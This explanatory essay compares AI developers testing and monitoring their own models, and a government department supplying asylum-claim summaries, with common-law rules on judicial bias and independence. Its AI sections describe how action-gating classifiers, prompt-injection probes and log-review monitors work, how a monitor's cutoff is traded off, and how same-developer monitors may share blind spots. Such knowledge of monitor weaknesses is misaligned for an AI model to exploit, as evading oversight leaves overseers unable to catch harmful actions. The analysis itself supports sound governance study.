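# Conflicts of interest when the overseen party builds the oversight tools

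## What it means for the overseen party to build its own oversight

A person has a conflict of interest when they have a duty to judge impartially but also have a stake in the result, whether or not the stake affects their judgment. Familiar examples are a judge who owns shares in one of the litigants and an auditor who depends on the client for next year's fee. Artificial intelligence (AI) has added newer ones. The companies that train AI models, here called developers, test their own models for danger and run the software that monitors them in use. Government departments buy AI that summarises evidence in disputes to which they are, or may soon become, a party. In both AI examples, the overseen party helps make the tool used for oversight.

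Other industries faced this problem long ago, and most brought in outsiders to do the checking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply, and that the public is right to distrust companies "checking their own homework". *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same image. People who say developers should not evaluate themselves are often the ones who would do it instead. That gives them an interest in the outcome, though it does not make them wrong. Several of Brundage's co-authors work at organisations that test models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and Goldfarb's company, Forum AI, builds evaluations.

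### A developer tests its own model

Before releasing a model, a developer tests what it can do and how it behaves, and publishes the results in a system card, the report that accompanies the release. The same company uses these results to decide whether to release the model, hold it back or add safeguards first.

An evaluation has five parts. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model can break into a company's computer network. Staff first assemble the tasks, say fifty simulated networks. They then try to draw out the model's full ability with good prompts, software tools and enough attempts, which is called elicitation. A grader marks each attempt. The grader may be a human expert, another AI model with a marking guide, or a short program that checks whether the model reached a hidden file. The developer compares the score with a threshold, a level above which the model needs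 stronger safeguards or is not released. Finally, staff write the report.

Choices at each stage can change the result without anyone falsifying anything. Suppose each of the model's attempts to break into a network has a 20% chance of success. An evaluator who allows one attempt per network will record a success rate of about 20%. An evaluator who allows ten independent attempts, and counts the network as breached if any of them succeeds, will record 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 89%. If the threshold is 50%, the choice between one attempt and ten determines whether the model crosses it.

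The grader matters just as much. Goldfarb and colleagues had experts label AI answers about the news, then tuned an automated grader until it reproduced the experts' labels. A leading AI model without that tuning agreed with the experts much less on every measure of source quality. The researchers also keep their test questions secret so that developers can't train models towards them. A developer that writes its own test already knows the questions and can rely only on internal discipline to keep them out of training.

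Brundage and colleagues find that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

### A developer's model watches another of its models

Evaluations mostly happen before release, whereas a monitor checks a model while it is in use. The monitor is a separate AI system that reads a record of the model's actions (commands, files opened, messages sent, and sometimes its written reasoning), scores the record against instructions about what counts as harmful, and raises a flag when the score passes a cutoff. Software may then block the action, or a person may investigate.

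Developers commonly use their own models as monitors. Anthropic's Claude Code lets Claude models write and run code on a user's behalf. Anthropic says that in the product's "auto mode", a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 checks each action against set criteria before it executes, replacing human approval. A separate probe scans incoming material for text that tries to hijack the agent. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), this arrangement caught more dangerous commands than manual review did in the company's testing. Anthropic also had outsiders attack the system, so the testing of the monitor was not wholly internal.

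OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents. According to the trade publication IT Brief UK, a system based on the company's GPT-5.4 Thinking model reads the agents' records within 30 minutes of the end of a session, assigns a category and severity to suspicious cases, and alerts staff. Monitoring these agents is sensitive because they can reach the code behind some of OpenAI's safeguards. As IT Brief UK described it, the review happens after the agents have acted, whereas Anthropic's classifier can stop an action before it happens.

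Whoever sets a monitor's cutoff has to trade missed harmful actions against false alarms. Suppose 100 out of a million actions are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will raise 90 correct flags and 9,999 false ones. A stricter cutoff would catch more harmful actions, but it would also raise more false alarms, which annoy customers or take up staff time. A developer that sets the cutoff on its own product bears the burden of every false alarm, while much of the harm from a miss may fall on someone else.

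### A department supplies the summaries

Governments use adjudication AI, which summarises, recommends or decides in court, tribunal and agency cases. The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, has a tool that turns the transcript of a claimant's interview into a short summary for the caseworker. The department assessed its own pilot of the tool in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). A minister later gave Parliament the main figures in the Home Office's written answer *Asylum*: specialists checked every summary before use and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and 23% of users were not fully confident in the rest. The Cabinet Office, another part of government, reviewed the methods.

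All asylum caseworkers have had the tool since April 2026. Open Rights Group, which campaigns against AI in immigration decisions, reported in its October 2026 briefing *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* that the Home Office has refused to release the prompts that govern the summaries and has no plans for an independent audit. The department answers that a human stays in charge. In *Asylum*, another parliamentary answer, the minister Alex Norris (2026) wrote that the tool cannot decide a claim and that caseworkers must read all the evidence.

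At this stage the Home Office is the decision-maker. It becomes the respondent, the party defending its decision, only if the claimant appeals to a tribunal. By then the summary may have influenced the refusal under appeal.

Tribunal judges also have AI tools, usually supplied by a department other than the Home Office. Eastern Eye reported that immigration judges have had training on a restricted version of Microsoft Copilot that produces case outlines and summaries. The Justice AI Unit, part of the Ministry of Justice, is piloting a tool in the Immigration and Asylum Chamber that turns hearings into transcripts and case notes. The Ministry of Justice and the Home Office belong to the same government, which is defending the appeal.

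The American example is closer to a pure case of an overseen party building its own oversight. According to the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Announces AI Enhancements for Hearings Recordings* (2025), the agency equipped its hearing offices nationwide with software that records hearings and uses generative AI to transcribe them. The hearings are on benefit claims that the agency has already refused. A claimant who loses again and goes to federal court argues against the agency using the agency's transcript.

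### Six powers over oversight

The overseen party may hold any of six powers: to choose the overseer, build the tool, pay for it, control access, edit the findings and end the arrangement. Identifying which of these it holds is more useful than calling the arrangement "independent" or "in-house", because those labels are imprecise.

An overseen party that chooses its own overseer can look for a lenient one, and Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop companies shopping for favourable auditors. Whoever builds the tool decides what it looks for, which is why they also want auditors to define their own measures instead of validating the company's. An overseer depends on the party that pays it. That party may also control access to everything the overseer needs to see, from a model's internal workings to a box of old letters. Edits to the overseer's findings range from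 harmless to serious, and Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors in an audit but not press for a different conclusion. The power to end the arrangement can strengthen all the other powers, since an overseer who expects dismissal may soften a finding without being asked.

| Power | Self-evaluation | Same-developer monitor | Home Office asylum summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
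| Choose the overseer | Developer assigns its own staff and picks any outside testers | Developer picks the monitoring model | Department employs the caseworker; the judiciary assigns the judge on appeal |
| Build the tool | Developer selects tasks, grader and threshold | Developer trains both models and writes the criteria | Department and a contractor, using OpenAI's GPT-4o |
| Pay for it | Developer | Developer, or customers through the price | Department |
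| Control access | Developer | Developer decides what the monitor reads and who sees the flags | Department holds the prompts and test records |
| Edit the findings | Developer writes the system card | Developer decides which results to publish | Department writes the refusal; the tribunal writes the appeal decision |
| End the arrangement | Developer, unless a law or contract requires the test | Developer; customers can leave | Department |

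The contractor is a company named Methods Analytics, according to Open Rights Group's *Automating the hostile environment*.

A developer that tests its own model can hold all six powers. Hiring a third-party evaluator removes only some of them. The evaluator may bring its own tests, but the developer still chooses the evaluator, usually pays it, and decides what it sees. Brundage and colleagues report that developers grant such access through one-off contracts and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

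Courts divide the powers of oversight much more. In *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), eleven appeals before the First-tier Tribunal (Tax Chamber) put about £15 million at stake, and the tax authority, HMRC, was the respondent. Judge Christopher McNall used Microsoft's Copilot Chat to summarise the papers, checked the summaries for accuracy and disclosed that he had done so. Microsoft built the tool, the judge used it through the judiciary's own platform, and he wrote the decision. HMRC did control access to its files, from which the taxpayers wanted documents. McNall doubted that HMRC had searched properly and ordered it to search again and hand over what it found, even documents that hurt its case. An outside evaluator can seldom get a comparable order against a developer.

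The government's control over the courts' AI is mainly financial. The justice minister Sarah Sackman (2025), in *Courts*, told Parliament that the Judicial Office, an office of the Ministry of Justice, had bought 300 Copilot 365 licences for senior judges. In another *Courts* answer, Sackman (2025) said that judges set their own policies on using AI. Adoption is joint, however, and the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* guides senior judges in working with the ministry on pilots, training and governance.

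### Bias, misconduct and independence

People use "bias" in at least three senses when they discuss these arrangements. Lawyers mean partiality, where the decision-maker favours one side or a reasonable onlooker might fear so. Statisticians mean error that leans in a consistent direction, whatever its cause. In public debate the word often means discrimination, where a system treats one group worse than another. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), guidance for judges, warns of bias in training data, which concerns error and discrimination and has little to do with anyone's stake in a case.

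The Home Office pilot shows why the senses need to be kept separate. The 9% failure rate measures how often the summaries failed, but not whether the errors favored one side. If the summaries lost helpful and damaging facts equally often, they were unreliable but not slanted. If they lost more of the facts that helped claimants, they were slanted, even though nobody intended it. If they failed mostly for speakers of one language, they were discriminatory. In each case, the department would still have a stake in the decisions.

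Mixing the senses of "bias" also produces a bad argument for AI in court. Research finds that human judges have cognitive and social biases, and some people conclude that machines should help or replace them. Lopes (2025), in *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*, rejects that conclusion, arguing that AI creates its own problems for procedural fairness. A simpler objection is that a more accurate summariser does not change the interest of the department that ordered it.

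A conflict of interest can make an overseer partial. When the same developer makes both the overseer and the model it oversees, there is also a risk of statistical error, because two models with similar training may have the same blind spots. This can lead to false agreement, in which both models accept the same false claim.

A conflict of interest can exist without misconduct. It arises as soon as one person or body has both the duty and the stake, whereas misconduct requires an act, such as hiding a failed test. Dame Victoria Sharp (2026), one of England's most senior judges, made this distinction in *Without Fear or Favour*, a speech on judicial independence. Legal Futures' *Senior judge warns AI could compromise judicial independence* quotes her as saying that a model the executive has procured "may, without impropriety, reflect executive priorities". Her other examples don't depend on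 misconduct either. For instance, a model that its makers have optimised for speed and settlement may undervalue a public hearing.

Impartiality is a state of mind, whereas structural independence depends on how an overseer is chosen, paid, equipped and removed. A tester on a developer's payroll may be impartial, but an outside evaluator with secure funding who decided years ago that every large model is dangerous is independent without being impartial. Independence is still worth having because outsiders can check it if the parties disclose the terms. Brundage and colleagues note that the public currently rarely sees the contracts under which developers give evaluators access.

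## How courts test a decision-maker for bias

Under an old common law maxim, no one may judge their own cause. This plainly rules out a judge who is also the plaintiff. Courts have had more trouble with judges who have a weaker connection to a dispute, such as a few shares or a former job, and they usually go back to a case about a canal.

In the 1830s William Dimes, lord of the manor of Rickmansworth, claimed land that the Grand Junction Canal ran across. The canal company obtained an injunction to stop him obstructing boats, and in 1848 the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, dismissed his appeal. Dimes then discovered that Cottenham held shares in the company. The High Court of Australia's *Ebner v The Official Trustee in Bankruptcy* (2000) lists 92 shares, most of which he held jointly or as an executor, and puts the total at about 0.8% of the company. In 1852 the House of Lords, then Britain's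 highest court, reversed Cottenham's orders. Lord Campbell said nobody could suppose that the shares had influenced Cottenham "in the remotest degree", but that the maxim that no man may judge his own cause had to be "held sacred". The Lords still upheld the injunction, because a Vice-Chancellor with independent powers had also ordered it.

### Why courts look at appearances

Actual bias means that the decision-maker's mind was in fact closed or committed to a result. To prove it, a party needs evidence of what the judge was thinking, and the best witness is usually the judge. In the High Court of Australia's *QYFM v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship, Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs* (2023), Chief Justice Kiefel and Justice Gageler said that objections on this ground are unusual and that the judge's own account of their state of mind would in practice settle the matter. That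 account may be sincere but wrong, because people don't always recognise their own prejudices. Virtually all claims therefore concern apprehended bias, according to Groves (2019), in *A Reasonably Reasonable Apprehension of Bias*.

A court that tests for apprehended bias does not have to find out what the judge was actually thinking. A ruling that a judge must step aside also implies no criticism, so other judges can make it more easily. The test suits the rule's purpose of keeping public confidence in the courts, because the public can only go by what it sees. However, it requires some fair judges to stand down. In *QYFM*, Justice Gordon cited the view that the fair-minded observer is generally mistaken, because decision-makers rarely have the biases that the observer fears.

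### The Australian test on its own facts

*Ebner* decided two appeals together, both about judges with interests in shares of ANZ, one of Australia's four big banks. In the first, a trustee in bankruptcy was suing to undo a transfer of property. ANZ was a creditor of the bankrupt and was helping to pay for the lawsuit. Justice Goldberg disclosed that he might benefit from a family trust that owned 8,000 to 9,000 ANZ shares, and heard the case despite an objection. In the second, *Clenae*, ANZ was suing borrowers, who were suing it back. Justice Mandie heard the case for 18 days and took a long time to write his decision. During that time his mother died and left him 2,400 ANZ shares. He found for the bank without telling either side about the shares.

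In the leading judgment, four judges of the High Court held that a judge must step aside if a fair-minded observer with no legal training might reasonably fear that the judge might not decide the question impartially. Lawyers call this the "double might". The possibility must be "real and not remote", but it need not be probable.

The test has three steps. The objector first identifies what might lead the judge to decide the case on something other than its merits. This could be an interest in the result, a tie to someone involved, something the judge has said or done, or information the judge learned outside the hearing. In both ANZ cases, it was the shares.

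The objector must then explain how that factor might lead the judge to depart from an impartial decision, because merely alleging an "interest" is not enough. Shares could sway a judge only if the ruling might change their value, so the court considered whether that was realistic. Mandie held 2,400 of ANZ's more than 1,508 million shares, or about one in every 628,000. If the case had cost the bank $1 million and shareholders had borne the whole loss, his holding would have fallen in value by about $1.59.

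Last, the court decides whether the fear of bias is reasonable. Both appeals in *Ebner* failed. The objectors could not succeed at this step because they had conceded that neither case could affect the value of the judge's shares.

The objectors had instead argued that *Dimes* automatically disqualified any judge with a direct financial interest, however small. The High Court of Australia rejected this, holding that *Dimes* had never equated owning shares in a litigant with having a stake in the outcome. An automatic rule would also be too narrow, because it would not cover a judge's loyalty to a cause, which can be as dangerous as money. It would be impractical, too, in a country with four major banks, where presumably every judge is a customer of one. Groves notes that Justice Kirby, who sat on the case, dismissed his colleagues' reading of *Dimes* as "ahistorical".

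The court left two strict rules in place. A judge with a direct and "not insubstantial" financial stake in the outcome must ordinarily step aside. And a judge can't sit in a case to which they are a party, even if they have no money at stake and nobody fears they would be unfair.

### A former prosecutor on the bench

QYFM is the pseudonym of a man from Burkina Faso whom an Australian court convicted of importing drugs in 2013 and sentenced to ten years in prison. He appealed against the conviction and lost. The government later cancelled his visa because of the sentence, and his challenge to that decision reached a three-judge bench of the Federal Court. Minutes before the hearing, the staff of one of the judges, Justice Bromwich, emailed the lawyers. Bromwich had noticed that morning that he had appeared against QYFM in the 2014 conviction appeal, when he was the Commonwealth's chief prosecutor.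 He declined to step aside, saying that the earlier appeal had concerned only a point of law and that he had learned nothing about QYFM from it that wasn't already in the court's papers. The bench then ruled unanimously against QYFM.

The High Court of Australia set the ruling aside. The factor at the first step was Bromwich's appearance against QYFM. Kiefel and Gageler would not have found it enough that Bromwich was chief prosecutor at the time, because QYFM could not explain how the office alone might sway him. The connection at the second step was that someone who has been another person's opponent may form an attitude to them that is hard to put aside. On whether the fear was reasonable, the judges thought a member of the public would separate the advocate from the cause less readily than a lawyer does, and would understand the disquiet of a man facing deportation who sees his former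 prosecutor "turn up as one of his judges".

Two of the seven judges, Justices Steward and Gleeson, disagreed because they accepted the first step but saw no logical connection at the second (Fulton and Murray, 2023, *Gremlins, Borgs, and judicial impartiality in multi-member courts*). All seven applied the same test to the same facts, so the steps give the argument a structure but do not determine the result.

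It made no difference that the other two Federal Court judges had agreed with Bromwich. Judges on a bench confer in private, and the public can't trust their decision if one of them should not have taken part.

### Harsh findings about the same party

A decision-maker who has already criticised someone can also look biased against them. In *SunshineLoans Pty Ltd v Australian Securities and Investments Commission* (2026), a High Court of Australia case, the trial judge had split the case so that he would first decide whether a lender had charged borrowers prohibited fees and then, if it had, set the penalty. He found against the lender. Chung's *Firm Views But Fair Mind* (2026) reports that he called one director's evidence "preposterous" and said the man had not tried to give it honestly. The regulator asked for $10.5 million in penalties, and the same director was due to testify again. The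 lender asked the judge to step aside, and he agreed because he thought it improper to assess the same person's credibility twice.

An appeal court told the trial judge to continue, and in March 2026 the High Court unanimously agreed with it. Two of the judges said the lender's argument failed at the second step. They reasoned that the trial judge had made his findings in the course of his job and was entitled to rely on them when he set the penalty, so they could not count as a departure from the merits. Justice Edelman said, however, that bias might arise if a judge implied that nothing the witness said at the second hearing would make any difference.

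The result can differ when the earlier finding comes from another case. In *British American Tobacco Australia Services Limited v Laurie* (2011), a judge had made a preliminary finding against the tobacco company in unrelated litigation and then faced the same issue again. The High Court held, three to two, that he had to step aside. Chief Justice French, who dissented, began by noting that the fear must be of partiality, so a party that merely expects to lose has no ground for objection.

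### England, Canada and the United States

Maitland Chambers' *Locabail (UK) Ltd v (1) Bayfield Properties Ltd* (1999), a digest of a leading case, describes England's two rules, one that disqualifies a judge automatically and one that depends on appearances. For most of its history the automatic rule covered only financial interests. In November 1998, the House of Lords ruled by three to two that General Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, had no immunity from extradition to Spain. Statewatch's *UK: Pinochet round two* recounts that Lord Hoffmann, who was in the majority, was also a director of a charity wholly controlled by Amnesty International, which had argued in the case for extradition. The House of Lords' *In re Pinochet* (1999) gives five other Law Lords' reasons for setting aside the ruling. They held that although Hoffmann stood to gain no money, he was so closely tied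 to a participant in the case that he was in effect judging his own cause.

The other English rule took its present form in a case about John Magill, the auditor of Westminster City Council. The council's leader, Dame Shirley Porter, had promoted the sale of council homes in marginal wards to win votes. Magill announced his provisional findings against her and others at a press conference, and later certified that they owed the council millions of pounds. Porter and the others argued that he had appeared biased. In *Magill v. Porter* (2001), better known as *Porter v Magill*, Lord Hope held in the House of Lords that the press conference was an error of judgment. An observer might have thought that Magill wanted publicity for himself and his firm, but wanting publicity did not mean he had already made up his mind.

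Lord Hope also settled the test for bias. Courts now consider whether a fair-minded and informed observer would conclude that there was a "real possibility" of bias. Until then, they had decided for themselves whether there was a "real danger" of it, which critics said put too much weight on the court's view and too little on the public's. Mondaq's *The Westminster District Audit Case Generally Applicable Legal Principles* quotes Lord Hope calling the change a "modest adjustment".

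Canada's test comes from the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Committee for Justice and Liberty v National Energy Board*. The energy board was about to choose between rival plans for a northern gas pipeline. Its chairman, Marshall Crowe, had earlier helped to plan one of them as a member of the consortium behind it. He had no financial interest left in the outcome, but the court held by five to three that he could not take part. Later courts took their wording from one of the dissenters, Justice de Grandpré. He asked whether an informed person who viewed the matter realistically and thought it through would consider it more likely than not that the decision-maker, consciously or unconsciously, would not decide fairly.

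In the United States, the constitutional guarantee of due process sets a minimum standard of impartiality for judges. In *Tumey v Ohio* (1927), a village mayor tried people for breaking the Prohibition laws and collected court costs only when he convicted them. He fined Ed Tumey $100 for possessing liquor and stood to receive $12 himself. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction because the arrangement offered a "possible temptation to the average man as a judge". It refused to treat $12 a case as trifling. The mayor's fee depended entirely on the verdict, whereas the value of Justice Mandie's shares in *Clenae*, up to $27,480, did not depend on who won.

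The American court later extended the rule to a mayor who kept none of the money. In *Ward v Monroeville* (1972), the fines he imposed supplied a large part of his village's revenue. The court held that his responsibility for the village's finances was a sufficient temptation.

*Caperton v Massey* (2009) concerned the choice of the judge. A West Virginia jury had ordered the coal company A.T. Massey to pay $50 million. Before the company appealed, its chief executive spent $3 million to help Brent Benjamin win a seat on the state's highest court, more than all of Benjamin's other supporters combined. Benjamin refused to step aside and voted with a three-to-two majority to overturn the award. The US Supreme Court held by five to four that due process had required him to withdraw, because someone with a personal stake had played such a large part in choosing the judge while the case was on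 its way to his court. The majority reached this conclusion without proof that he was actually biased. Chief Justice Roberts, in dissent, listed 40 questions that the majority had left open, starting with how much money is too much.

Federal judges in the United States must also obey a statute that is stricter than the Constitution. It requires them to withdraw whenever someone might reasonably question their impartiality, and whenever they own a financial interest in a party, "however small".

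| Law | When the judge must step aside | Whether a small financial stake disqualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | An observer might reasonably fear that the judge might not be impartial | Only if the outcome could realistically affect its value |
| England | The judge has a personal interest in the outcome, or an observer would see a real possibility of bias | In principle yes, but judges disregard negligible effects |
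| Canada | An informed person would think it more likely than not that the decision would be unfair | Traditionally yes, if the stake in the outcome is direct |
| US due process | The probability of actual bias is too high to tolerate | Yes if it depends on the result, as the $12 did; a trifling or remote stake does not |
| US federal statute | Someone might reasonably question the judge's impartiality, or a listed conflict exists | Yes, even one share in a party |

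On paper, the Australian test is the easiest of the general tests to meet. The Canadian test is harder, since a real possibility may fall well short of "more likely than not". Australia and England, at least, differ less on small shareholdings. *Ebner* quotes Lord Bingham, a leading English judge, who wrote in 1995 that he did not think a judge would stand down over shares unless the case could have "a more than negligible effect on his fortune".

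### What the observer knows

The result often depends on how much the court assumes the observer knows. In Australia the observer broadly understands the facts and the kind of decision the judge has to make, but doesn't know the law or the particular judge's character in detail. The observer is "neither complacent nor unduly sensitive or suspicious", as Kiefel and Gageler put it in *QYFM*, and knows that a judge's training and oath make it easier to put irrelevant matters aside. But the observer also knows that judges are human and can still be influenced by something they have deliberately dismissed.

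A judge's own assurances carry little weight. Justice Gordon would have disregarded the reasons Bromwich gave for staying on, because the test concerns how the situation looked. But she would have let him put facts on the record beforehand, such as how much he remembered of the earlier case. English law gives more weight to what the judge knew. Under *Locabail*, a judge who was unaware of the supposed conflict could not have been influenced by it, so the appearance of bias disappears.

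Critics have long complained that judges have invented an observer who agrees with them. Groves (2009), in *The Rule Against Bias*, asks whether the observer is "little more than the court in disguise" and calls the figure's objectivity "often a mirage". The High Court of Australia had to consider whether the device was "unnecessary" and "wholly artificial" in Michael Wilson & Partners Limited v. Nicholls and Ors, and decided to keep it.

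There is good evidence for the complaint. In his later article, Groves points to cases in which a unanimous High Court disagreed with a unanimous lower court about what the observer would think. He also describes *CNY17*, a refugee case in which officials had sent the reviewing body irrelevant and damaging material about the applicant. Two of the three appeal judges saw no problem, in part because they credited the observer with an expert's knowledge of very complicated migration law, so that few members of the public could have reasoned as the observer did. The High Court later reversed their decision by three to two.

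Groves also worries that treating the reasonableness of the fear as a separate third step gives judges another chance to replace the observer's view with their own. The court in *Ebner* described two steps and mentioned reasonableness afterwards, but Kiefel and Gageler counted three steps in *QYFM*.

Still, asking what the observer would think does seem to change some results. In two older criminal cases, Australian courts let former prosecutors try people they had prosecuted, reasoning that the prosecutor had only done an advocate's ordinary job. That reasoning persuades lawyers, but in *QYFM* the High Court considered how a lay person would see it and held that it would no longer reassure them. Judges still decide what the observer would think, and nobody surveys the public to check whether they are right.

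### Who rules on an objection, and two exceptions

In most common law courts, a judge sitting alone decides whether they themselves appear biased. This practice fits poorly with the maxim that no one should judge their own cause, and critics told the Australian Law Reform Commission that it demands "an almost inhuman level of impartiality". The Commission recommended that judges be able to pass the question to a colleague. For benches of several judges, Fulton and Murray count a majority of five in *QYFM* who held that the whole bench must ultimately be satisfied that no member appears biased. Practice elsewhere varies widely. Justices of the US Supreme Court decide for themselves, while New Zealand's Supreme Court leaves the question to the judges who were not challenged.

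Judges have a duty to hear the cases their court assigns them. If a flimsy complaint were enough to remove a judge, parties could keep complaining until they got a judge they liked. The High Court of Australia called that prospect "intolerable". It also noted that a judge who made a special effort to get a particular case might raise questions of actual bias.

A party who knows about a conflict and does not object gives up the right to complain later. This exception, called waiver, explains why judges disclose their shareholdings even where the law does not require it. Usually nobody objects, and the hearing goes ahead.

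The other exception, necessity, lets a conflicted decision-maker act when nobody else can. *Clenae* would have been such a case if Justice Mandie's shares had disqualified him. An important witness had died after the trial, and only Justice Mandie had seen him testify. A new judge would have had to assess the dead man's honesty from his diary notes. Necessity can also come from a statute. If Parliament gives a task to only one tribunal, that tribunal must perform it despite a conflict, because otherwise the rule against bias would defeat the statute.

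### Officials, companies and the limits of the comparison

The rule against bias covers jurors, tribunal members, coroners, councillors, ministers and other officials as well as judges. In *Isbester v Knox City Council* (2015), the High Court of Australia held that a council employee should not have taken part in deciding whether to destroy a dog, because she had been the driving force behind the prosecution of its owner after an attack. She had no financial interest in the decision, but a person who brings a charge tends to want vindication.

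Courts apply the rule less strictly to functions that are less like judging. Few officials have a judge's security of tenure, and many are supposed to carry out policies. In *Minister for Immigration v Jia* (2001), the High Court let an immigration minister cancel a man's visa even though the minister had gone on the radio and criticised an earlier decision in the man's favour. Politicians have to be able to express views in public. The rule also applies to a caseworker who decides asylum claims, but less strictly than to a judge.

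A company that tests its own product exercises no public power, so the rule against bias doesn't apply to it. No court will strike down a system card because the developer wrote it. For developers, the legal tests can only help show when a reader has good reason to discount a result.

Used that way, the steps in *Ebner* work quite well. The factor is the developer's stake in releasing its model. The connection is that a tester's choices can change the result, such as whether to allow one attempt at each task or ten, which in the earlier example moved the success rate from 20% to 89%. The fear of bias seems reasonable because a bad result can delay a product on which the company's revenue depends. That stake is closer to the Ohio mayor's $12 than to Justice Mandie's shares. A tester on a flat salary with no shares in the company still resembles the mayor in *Ward*, who kept none of the fines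 but had a village to finance. The closest match may be the ban on judges sitting in cases to which they are a party, since the developer's own conduct and product are being examined.

A developer that picks its own outside evaluator just before a release has some of the influence that troubled the court in *Caperton*, though the evaluator holds no public office. In *SunshineLoans*, harsh findings didn't disqualify a judge from the next stage of the case. By the same reasoning, a developer has a weak argument for refusing to work again with an evaluator merely because its last report was critical.

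The two exceptions, waiver and necessity, are of limited help to developers. Waiver requires the informed consent of the people the rule protects, and the public has not agreed to a developer's private contract with its evaluator. A developer could plead necessity if nobody else had the access or skill to test its model, which will sometimes be true. But a developer decides who gets access and so can create the necessity itself, unlike Justice Mandie, who did nothing to bring about his conflict.

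The best argument against comparing evaluators to judges is that judges settle rights, while evaluators report facts. When a court upholds a deportation, no experiment can show whether it was right, and the person has to leave regardless. A fair process is most of what the loser can ask for. But if a developer says that its model broke into 12 of 50 simulated networks, someone else can run the model on the same networks and count. Other people can expose a false report whatever its author's motives, and profiting from a report doesn't make it false. Scientists test their own theories all the time, and their colleagues deal with the partiality by trying to repeat the results.

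This argument is strong when the checking happens. Often it can't, because developers rarely publish the precise conditions of a test, as Brundage and colleagues found. Repeating the count also won't show whether 50% was a sensible threshold or whether ten attempts were enough, since those are matters of judgment. A developer may also release the model based on its own report, before anyone has had time to repeat the test.

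Magill's work in *Porter v Magill* fell between the two kinds. He established facts, as an evaluator does, but he also certified what people owed, which is much more like judging. The House of Lords applied the bias test to him, but was reassured that the people he had found against could have a court rehear the entire matter. The same reasoning suggests that a developer's stake matters less when outsiders can redo more of its evaluation. Readers need to take very little on trust if the developer publishes the tasks, gives others access to the model, and uses a short program to check whether the model reached a hidden file. They have to take far more on trust when a developer concludes, from evidence that only its own staff have seen, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

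## How law and auditing rules test an institution's independence

When a judge has a conflict of interest, the usual remedy is to give the case to another judge. That does not help if the conflict comes with the job. If a village pays its bills from the fines its mayor imposes as a judge, the next mayor will have the same reason to convict, however fair-minded they are.

Courts test the independence of the institution as well as the person. Alexi's *Is there an individual or collective aspect to judicial independence?*, a legal research note, quotes a Canadian judge, Justice Le Dain, who wrote in 1985 that judicial independence is "not merely a state of mind or attitude" but also a status that "rests on objective conditions or guarantees". In his view, a judge can have every personal protection and still not be independent if the court depends on the government for something essential to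 its work.

### Tenure, pay and control of the court's work

Le Dain was deciding the case of Walter Valente, an Ontario driver convicted of careless driving. A Provincial Court judge had refused to hear an appeal over Valente's sentence because he felt unable to say whether he was independent. The provincial government set the judge's salary and pension, and the Attorney General, whose lawyers prosecuted in his court, was also responsible for running it. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Walter Valente v. Her Majesty the Queen* (1985) laid down three conditions for an independent court and found that Ontario's judges met them.

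One condition is security of tenure. According to another note from Alexi, a judge's term may last until retirement, for a fixed number of years or for "a specific adjudicative task", so long as the government can't cut it short in a discretionary or arbitrary way. Even someone appointed to decide a single case therefore has secure tenure if nobody can remove them before they finish.

Financial security means that the law guarantees the judge's salary and pension. The government may set the amount but can't interfere with it arbitrarily. Administrative control means that judges decide who hears which case and when their court sits, and direct the staff who arrange this. The court thought judges should perhaps run more of their own affairs, but it didn't make that a constitutional requirement.

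Canada later tightened the rule on pay. To reduce its deficit, Prince Edward Island had cut pay by 7.5% for public employees who earned more than $28,000, including three Provincial Court judges. The cut didn't single out judges, but in *Reference Re Remuneration of Judges of the Provincial Court (P.E.I.)*, the majority of the Supreme Court of Canada held that a government can't cut judges' pay without first going through an independent process. Otherwise, judges might have to negotiate their salaries with a government that regularly appears before them.

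### A village that lived on fines

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Ward v Monroeville* shows how a court can measure financial dependence. A village mayor had fined a driver $50 for each of two traffic offences. The mayor kept none of the fines he imposed, but he presided over the village council and accounted to it for the village's finances. According to the Court, fines and fees from the mayor's court supplied between 37% and 51% of the village's revenue each year from 1964 to 1968. When a new state law threatened that income, the village hired consultants to study the loss.

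The money also seems to have affected the charges. The police chief, whom the mayor had appointed, testified that he charged people under village ordinances instead of state law whenever he had a choice. The village kept the fines from ordinance cases, while fines under state law went to the county.

The justices contrasted Monroeville with Xenia, another Ohio town, whose mayor the Court had allowed to try cases in 1928. Both towns received money from fines, but Monroeville's mayor had wide personal responsibility for the budget. Xenia's mayor was one of five commissioners who governed the town with a city manager, so his connection to its finances was too remote to disqualify him.

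Two justices dissented in *Ward*. Justice White wrote that the majority must be assuming either that every mayor would ignore his oath or that enough would do so to justify a blanket rule, and he could assume neither. Ohio law already let defendants object to the mayor hearing their case. The majority replied that if this meant a defendant had to prove special prejudice, the law "requires too much and protects too little".

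### The officer who convened a court-martial

Alexander Findlay, a lance sergeant in the Scots Guards, developed post-traumatic stress disorder after seeing friends killed in the Falklands War. In Northern Ireland in 1990, after drinking heavily, he held members of his unit at gunpoint and fired two shots, which hit a television. He pleaded guilty to seven charges. A court-martial sentenced him to two years in prison, demoted him and dismissed him from the army.

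The European Court of Human Rights' *Findlay v. The United Kingdom* (1997) describes how much of a court-martial one man controlled. Major General Corbett, the "convening officer", decided the charges and the type of court-martial. He appointed the prosecuting officer and an officer to assist the defence. He named two of the court-martial's five members, and their commanding officers chose the other three. All five were below him in rank and served in units stationed in the district he commanded. He could dissolve the court-martial during the trial, and its sentence had no effect until he approved it as "confirming officer".

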